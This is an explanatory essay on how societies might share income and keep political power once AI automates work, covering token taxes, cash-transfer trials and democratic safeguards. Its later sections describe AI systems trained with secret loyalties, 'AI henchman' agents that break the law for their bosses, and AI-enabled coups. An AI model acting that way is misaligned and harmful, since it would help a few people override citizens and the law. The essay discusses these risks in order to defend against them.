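Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of it. This makes natural resources attractive to tax, but a tax can't collect more than they earn. If a field earns its owner $100 a year, she would rather give it away than pay $101 a year in tax. Resources earn about 5% of the world's income, so even a perfect resource tax could collect only about 5% of that income. A real one would collect less, because assessors find it hard to separate the value of farmland from the value of its irrigation system.

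Trammell and Patel conclude that such taxes can't hold down inequality. They could still prevent poverty. In a country with an average income of $60,000, the 5% share that goes to resources is $3,000 per person, which is too little to live on. But if the economy grew twelvefold and that share stayed the same, the same tax could replace all of today's wages. Resources might earn much more than 5% in the very long run, if robot factories and solar panels filled the available land.

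### A tax on tokens

AI companies usually charge business customers by the token, a piece of text that is often a little shorter than a word. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes adding a tax to that price. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the tax is 10%, the AI company pays $0.10 to the government of the country where the customer uses them, wherever the data centre is. Kenya could therefore raise revenue from an American model, which it can't do by taxing American profits.

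The company that rents out the computers would check the bill in up to three stages. It would first try to verify the number of tokens without access to the model. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount based on average use. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model. The number of tokens in the same sentence varies by model and language, so each family of models would need its own rate. People who run a model on their own computer would escape these checks, a problem that Irwin and colleagues leave for further research.

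The proposed token tax would apply only to final consumers, so that it doesn't discourage firms from investing in AI. Part of the case for taxing robots is that employers pay tax on workers but little on software, which encourages them to replace people. Exempting businesses from the token tax would leave that incentive in place. An insurance company that replaced 80 clerks with AI, for example, would pay no token tax.

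Taxing only consumers' AI subscriptions might not raise much. A 10% tax on a $20 monthly subscription raises $24 a year. If every American had one and the government shared the proceeds equally, everyone would get back the $24 they paid. For the revenue to replace wages, the tax would have to be far higher, or people would have to spend far more on AI.

Korinek and Lee Lockwood warn that taxing robots, compute or tokens without a coherent framework could hinder innovation and still leave the government short of revenue. They expect taxes on human consumption to work while people are still the main consumers. If AI systems came to use most of what the economy produced, the government would need to tax those systems directly. Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

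### What cash has done so far

The largest American trial of regular cash payments began in late 2020. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped to fund, recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes in Texas and Illinois. It randomly chose 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and the rest received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues published the first results in 2024. People who received the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. They earned about $1,500 a year less from other sources, but their total income was still much higher. Most of the extra time went to leisure. Stress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but the improvement later faded.

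Alaska's dividend, paid since 1982, is smaller but reaches almost everyone. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found no fall in the share of Alaskans with a job, though the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that some people worked less, while others found work because residents spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants.

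These results are good evidence that modest payments don't make most people stop working. After full automation, whether people kept working would hardly matter, because nobody would need their work. The extra spending that may have created jobs in Alaska would mostly create work for machines. Participants in the trial also knew the payments would end and could expect to live on wages afterwards. The trial had only 1,000 recipients across two states, so it couldn't show what happens to rents when everyone gets the money. Trump accounts provide no evidence yet, because the oldest children who qualify for the Treasury's $1,000 don't turn 18 until 2043.

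The trials also can't show whether a government would keep paying people it no longer needed, since a nonprofit had promised the money for a fixed period. Alaska's longer record isn't entirely reassuring, because its politicians cut a popular dividend while the recipients were still voters, workers and business owners.

### Do welfare states already support a non-working majority?

Matt Bruenig, the founder of the People's Policy Project, a left-wing American think tank, argues that supporting people who don't work is nothing new, because welfare states already do it for most of their population. Fewer than half of Americans have a job, about 163 million out of 340 million. The others are mostly children, pensioners, students, carers and people with disabilities. Rich countries have institutions that can send money to all of these groups every month, and could use them to pay people who lose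 their jobs, such as accountants.

A common argument is that welfare states support non-workers by taxing workers, who hold political power. Workers accept the taxes partly because they were once children and expect to be old. Many non-workers also depend directly on someone's wages, as a nurse's child does. If a machine replaces the nurse, her child loses that support, and the state loses the taxes that would have paid to replace it.

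Bruenig's best example is pensioners, who can't strike but whose pensions governments find very hard to cut. This suggests that votes alone can protect people. But younger workers would also resist a cut that might one day affect them. No country has yet had many voters and almost no workers, so the example can't show whether transfers would continue in one that did. Bruenig does answer the claim that such a society would be impossible to administer.

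### Should people be able to sell their share?

Whoever hands out shares has to decide whether people may sell them. Bruenig's 2018 plan for an American wealth fund would give every adult one share that pays a dividend and that they can't sell. *AI 2040* would let people sell their claims on resources in space, and critics have objected strongly.

Roughly 20 billion galaxies are within reach, or about 2.5 for each person alive. If together they were worth as much as everything people own on Earth, about $500 trillion, each person's share would be worth $62,500. If they were worth 1% of that, each share would be worth $625. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because almost all of the value lies millions of years in the future.

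The case for free sale is that people want different things. A grandmother in Manila may prefer a better flat to a galaxy, and a ban would stop a trade that both she and the buyer want. One option considered for the scenario was to make people wait before they could sell, but even this was thought somewhat paternalistic. One reader doubts that mass selling would happen, because buyers on Earth could afford only a small part of what was on offer.

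Critics cite Russia, which in 1992 began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a small group controlled much of Russian industry, though rigged auctions also contributed. Unequal ownership could matter even more if people held claims on space. A second house adds little to a billionaire's comfort, but if people could live for as long as they had energy, someone with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one.

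One critic would therefore ban the sale of these claims, noting that the law already stops people from selling their organs or signing away their Social Security benefits. The ban would have to cover thousand-year leases and loans secured on the claim, or buyers would use those instead. Another proposal is to hand out only the nearest resources now and leave the rest for later generations to allocate. A similar suggestion from the scenario is to hand out 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. Staggering the handouts would limit what anyone could lose by selling early, but people might copy themselves to collect more shares in later rounds, unless the law counted all the copies as one person.

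The Russian example is a strong argument against letting people sell their shares before they can know what they own, but a weaker one for a permanent ban. A ban would also protect people only if they had a regular income. A woman with no wage or dividend will sell her share for whatever she can get, and if the law forbids that, she can't pay her rent, however large her share is.

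## How could people keep a political say?

A government can reverse any scheme for sharing income, so recipients need to be able to vote out a government that tries to end it. Whether they could still do that once nobody needed their work depends partly on why governments gave them the vote.

### Did democracy spread because people were useful?

States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until about two hundred years ago. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson link the change to industry. In a farming society, the rich owned land, which a popular government could easily divide among the peasants. A car factory is much harder to divide without ruining it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists therefore had less to fear from voters. They also gained from some things voters wanted, such as schools.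 Tech Policy Press' *When We Are No Longer Needed* points out that by the late nineteenth century, industrialists depended more and more on educated workers. Refusing people the vote also became more dangerous, since workers lived close together in cities, could stop long supply chains by striking, and served in mass armies.

In 2021 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, applied this theory to automation. If machines did the work and the fighting, nobody would have to give in to strikers or to men who refused conscription, and automated police could put down a revolt. The rich would also have more to lose from democracy, because most voters might live on government payments and want much larger ones, and seizing a factory is less disruptive when nobody works in it. Garfinkel would bet against democracy in the long run, though he warned that theories about its rise are very hard to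 confirm. He also pointed out that other trends, such as European witch-hunting, faded after two centuries, but he didn't count how many have lasted.

Being needed as workers doesn't seem to have been enough to win people the vote. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, notes that the first Manchester factories needed masses of unskilled workers, yet at most well-to-do men could vote. Democracy became secure in the advanced economies only in the middle of the twentieth century, after wages had risen and incomes had become more equal. In the postwar period, 75% of the richest fifth of countries were democracies, compared with 9% of the poorest two-fifths. If democracy depends on wealth and equality, full automation would both help and harm it, because it would make countries much richer but much less equal.

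In Boix's theory, people accept losing an election if they would lose more by imposing a dictatorship. The rich mind taxes less when they have more left after paying them, and they fear voters less when they can move their assets abroad. Garfinkel may therefore be too pessimistic about the motives of the rich, since factories without workers could go almost anywhere. But a democracy that the rich tolerate because they can escape its taxes wouldn't do much for people who live on government payments.

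Boix thinks elections may push politicians in rich democracies to respond to the damage AI does. He worries more about poorer countries, which could lose their factories to automated ones in rich countries and whose governments could gain new surveillance tools. In *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), which covers 1920 to 2019, democracies that began to decay survived more often than they broke down, and wealth and competition between parties helped them survive. But all of those democracies still needed workers and soldiers, so the pattern may not hold where AI replaces them.

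### Can a society share out power on purpose?

Trammell and Patel accept that people's work will lose its value, and they consider it hopeless to steer technology so that labour stays necessary forever. In reply to Garfinkel, they compare political power to physical fitness. People used to keep fit through physical work, and when that work disappeared, many put on weight. The solution was to exercise at the gym rather than return to farm work. Similarly, a society could deliberately give people the power they used to have as a by-product of their jobs.

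Trammell and Patel consider whether people could draw power from the ability to do damage, which AI might spread widely. A worker could, for example, threaten to release a virus unless the rich paid him $100,000 a year. But if a million people could each release a deadly virus, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, there would be a 63% chance of at least one release that year. Trammell and Patel hope for something milder, which would let people demand a say without being able to devastate the world, but it is hard to see what that would be.

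A power to withhold permission would be safer. Suppose a country built its automated factories and police to shut down unless at least 15 of 20 regional assemblies reauthorised them every month. Citizens would then have something like the power to strike, even if they had no jobs. But strikers withhold their own labour, while this veto would depend on how the machines were programmed, so anyone who could reprogram them could abolish it.

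The gym comparison fails for the same reason. A clerk can exercise without his employer's permission, but citizens could keep their power only with the cooperation of the people who would gain most by taking it away. Trammell and Patel's reply to Garfinkel shows that democracy could exist without useful workers, but not that it would last. They also want to spread the ownership of capital, not just the income from it, partly to keep power dispersed. That would help as long as courts enforced the owners' rights.

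### Measuring human influence

Researchers have proposed several safeguards, which suit different dangers.

| Safeguard | Where it could help | Where it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring human influence | Gradual disempowerment, if people act on the results | A sudden seizure of power |
| Reserving decisions for humans | Gradual disempowerment | Strong competition from countries that automate everything |
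| AI delegates | Politics in which people still have votes | A state that no longer needs anything from them |
| AI systems that obey the law | Illegal orders from officials | Rulers who can change the law or retrain the systems |
| Limits on control of automated forces | A coup by a small group | A takeover by AI systems that get around the limits |

People need a way to notice if they are gradually losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make and how much those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much popular content people still create. For the state, they would measure how complicated laws have become, as a sign of whether people can understand them, and how much elections and similar procedures still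 affect what governments do.

An inspector could check how well a benefits officer reviews AI decisions by planting 100 wrong decisions among the real ones and seeing how many she catches. Airports already test baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons. The inspector would learn less by counting the decisions she approves. If she has to approve 400 in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, yet every one would count as a human decision. Counting how often she overrules the system isn't much better, since she might agree with it because it is right.

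Measurements also have to lead to action. For example, a law could require parliament to vote on any office where staff missed more than half of the planted errors. Nobody yet knows what level of AI influence would be hard to reverse, and Kulveit and colleagues list this among the questions that need research.

### Reserving decisions for humans

Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, or keep AI out of some areas. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that people should deliberate on high-impact choices even if an AI system would choose better, because they will forget how to govern if they stop. To protect institutions that deal with long-term problems, Sahoo would also let only a supermajority change their budgets.

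Sahoo accepts that this would waste time and money. In his simulation, more conventional remedies, such as procedures for contesting AI decisions, only postpone an irreversible loss of human capacity, from 15–20 years to 25–35. These figures depend on his model's assumptions and aren't a forecast.

Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs, the more a company gains by evading it, and a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. But the cost varies a lot between decisions. A country that kept human judges for 10,000 serious criminal trials a year would spend little on them, while one that made people approve every payment between companies would bring its economy to a halt. Limits are most likely to last for rare and important decisions, such as starting a war, sending someone to prison or changing what the government's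 AI systems are for.

### AI delegates

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with other AI systems. Suppose a ministry publishes a 900-page bill on Monday and accepts comments until Friday. A tenant's delegate could read it overnight, find a clause ending her right to appeal to a human official, and object in her name.

The ministry could have its own AI system read ten million such objections and reply politely to each, so delegates need to be able to offer or threaten something. While elections matter, they can offer votes. If the delegates of two million tenants found that all those tenants would support whichever party restored the right of appeal, the parties would have to take notice in an election that a million votes might decide. Once votes stop mattering, delegates will have little to bargain with, however well they negotiate.

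Delegates would also faithfully pass on opinions that AI had already shaped. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that direct democracy could give people more power over the state but leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture. A delegate might help the tenant more by asking why she holds an opinion and telling her what the other side thinks than by simply carrying out her wishes.

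### AI systems that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents in government and other high-stakes work should refuse illegal orders. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". It obeys the law only to keep its boss out of trouble, so it will break the law when its boss is unlikely to face consequences.

Human officials have more to fear from lawsuits than AI systems do. In one of the paper's examples, a prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to prevent permanent damage to his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. Under American law, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and forged the same note, he couldn't sue it, because it isn't a legal person, or the medical staff, because it had deceived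 them. In states where he couldn't sue the state either, he would have nobody to hold responsible for the loss of his sight.

Governments could refuse to use AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position, but they doubt that refusing would be wise, since officials may need AI to supervise private AI systems, and other countries might use AI agents anyway. In a related article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify that an agent will obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before giving it any power.

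Such a system would still obey a bad law. In 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The police had already arrested many of the Communist members, and stormtroopers filled the building during the vote. An AI clerk that checked only whether the act had passed would have obeyed it. A better one might also have checked whether the vote was free, but someone has to decide in advance how far an AI system may question a parliament. The proposal also doesn't replace the protection provided by human officials, who can refuse to carry out an order that is legal but cruel.

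Lawyers are still working on basic questions, such as whether an AI agent could have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) critically examines that idea. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal in August 2025, but the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) does not try to present a consensus.

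### Who controls the automated army?

The most dangerous illegal order is an order to seize power. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes how AI could remove the obstacle of people refusing such orders. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup with a skill nobody else could match.

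Automation makes coups easier partly because copies of one system behave alike. Suppose a coup needs 100 army units to obey, and each has a 95% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is only 0.6%. If all 100 run the same AI model, the chance is 95%. Real soldiers watch what other units do, so their decisions aren't independent, but watching each other can spread refusal as well as obedience.

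Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI from several developers, so that no single hidden loyalty affects every system. This wouldn't be enough by itself. If five independently built systems each had a 95% chance of obeying an illegitimate order, there would still be a 77% chance that all five obeyed. If developers trained each system to refuse such orders, and the training had a 50% chance of working on each one, the chance that all five obeyed would fall to about 3%. Armies therefore need systems that reliably refuse, as well as a variety of developers. They also need inspectors who can look for secret loyalties.

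They also need a rule about who may change the systems. Otherwise, a president who can't order the army's robots to arrest the opposition could quickly have them retrained to obey that order. Retraining could require the consent of a court and a parliamentary committee, which would need their own AI systems to check what the new training does.

### Should people secure their rights early?

Most of these safeguards would be easier to win while governments still need people. Today's police officers and soldiers would themselves be affected by whether limits on police power are adopted, but if voters wait until the police force is automated, they would have to ask its commander to accept those limits. This suggests securing binding rights that are hard to repeal as soon as possible.

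It is hard to tell how long people have to secure a political say. In Korinek and Suh's model, output would fall to zero if people stopped working, even if they did only a fifth of all tasks. Strikes could therefore remain powerful until machines could do almost everything, then lose their power within a few years. Soldiers could lose their leverage before or after nurses do. Rules about armed force seem the most urgent, since a government with an automated army could ignore most other rights.

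People who act early may also lock in the wrong rules. The American constitution gave every state two senators, as a concession to the small states, and provided that no state could lose its equal vote without its consent. California now has over 65 times as many people as Wyoming and the same number of senators. A law written in 2027 could do similar damage if it defined a human decision as one with a human signature. Sahoo fears that AI systems built around the values of 2026 could still be allocating resources in 2050, when people might want something else.

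One way to limit the danger is to protect people's ability to change the rules and leave the rest flexible. Regular elections, access to a human court and joint control over retraining should be hard to abolish, while tax rates and technical definitions should be easy to revise. Expiry dates can help if they apply to the government's powers rather than to people's rights. For example, permission to use armed police drones could lapse every two years unless parliament renews it, so a deadlock would end the permission. The right of appeal should not lapse this way, because citizens would lose it whenever parliament was deadlocked over renewal.

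But even a well-worded right has to be enforced. If people win a right in 2027, judges and police may need to defend it in 2045, and by then AI systems may do both jobs. Winning the right early is much more useful if it also settles how those systems work.

### Slowing AI down so that institutions can adapt

A slower pace would give people more time to build these safeguards. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* asks whether democratic institutions could cope with growth of 20–30% a year. At that rate, an economy would grow to 2.5 to 3.7 times its size during a five-year parliament, compared with about 1.1 times at 2% growth. Voters would judge a government on promises it had made under very different conditions. Boix's hope that elections will correct the damage also depends on holding enough of them before the damage becomes permanent.

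The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* proposes that governments delay superintelligence by treaty. AI companies have suggested less. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators might find a reason to stop, but their presence alone doesn't slow development.

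Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. There are serious arguments against slowing down. A five-year delay would also postpone any medicine that AI might discover, and a country that slowed down alone could lose influence over how others use the technology.

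Slowing AI development could even concentrate power. If a government let only one company continue under strict supervision, the leaders of both would have the exclusive access to advanced AI that Davidson and colleagues warn about. A slowdown would be safer if courts, opposition parties and outside researchers could use the same systems.

A five-year delay in AI development would do little for democracy if politicians spent all of it arguing, and political reform can be slow. The last time Congress proposed an amendment to the American constitution and the states promptly ratified it was in 1971. A delay would be more useful if it came with a list of what had to be in place before development continued, such as tests for secret loyalties and an agreed way to retrain military systems.

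### What one person can do

One vote rarely decides an election, but it is far more likely to decide a local election than a presidential one. Andrew Gelman and colleagues estimated that an average American voter had about a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Local elections also matter because local governments often decide which surveillance tools the police buy. Voters can ask candidates more useful questions than whether they are for or against AI. For example, they can ask who could order the city's police drones to act and who could refuse, or how long someone would wait to speak to a person with the authority to restore benefits that software had stopped.

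Unions can bargain over AI while employers still need their members. A hospital union might win six months' notice before the hospital automates a job, and a rule that nurses can overrule the software that assigns patients. That contract loses its force if the hospital no longer employs nurses, so the union would be wise to seek a law that also gives patients a right to a human decision. Patients can defend that law after the nurses have gone, at least while courts still listen to them.

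People without a union can join or start an association. A tenant who loses an automated appeal may not be able to afford a lawyer, but a tenants' association with 2,000 members who each pay $25 a year has $50,000 a year to spend. It can also collect cases that show a pattern and demand records that a ministry is reluctant to publish, such as how often officials overrule the software. This work is worth doing even if AI progress stalls, because bad software already makes decisions about people.

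Some people can do more through their jobs than through their votes. A city employee who writes the contract for a new benefits system can require it to record every decision and let staff reverse any of them. An engineer at an AI company can ask who can change a model's loyalties, refuse to help hide the answer, and report any secret instructions she finds. She may lose her job for it, so legal protection for whistleblowers matters. 80,000 Hours says research is probably the best way to work on gradual disempowerment for now, because nobody knows which remedies would succeed. It considers machine learning, history, economics, sociology and political science useful backgrounds, and expects careers in AI policy to matter more once researchers understand the problem better.
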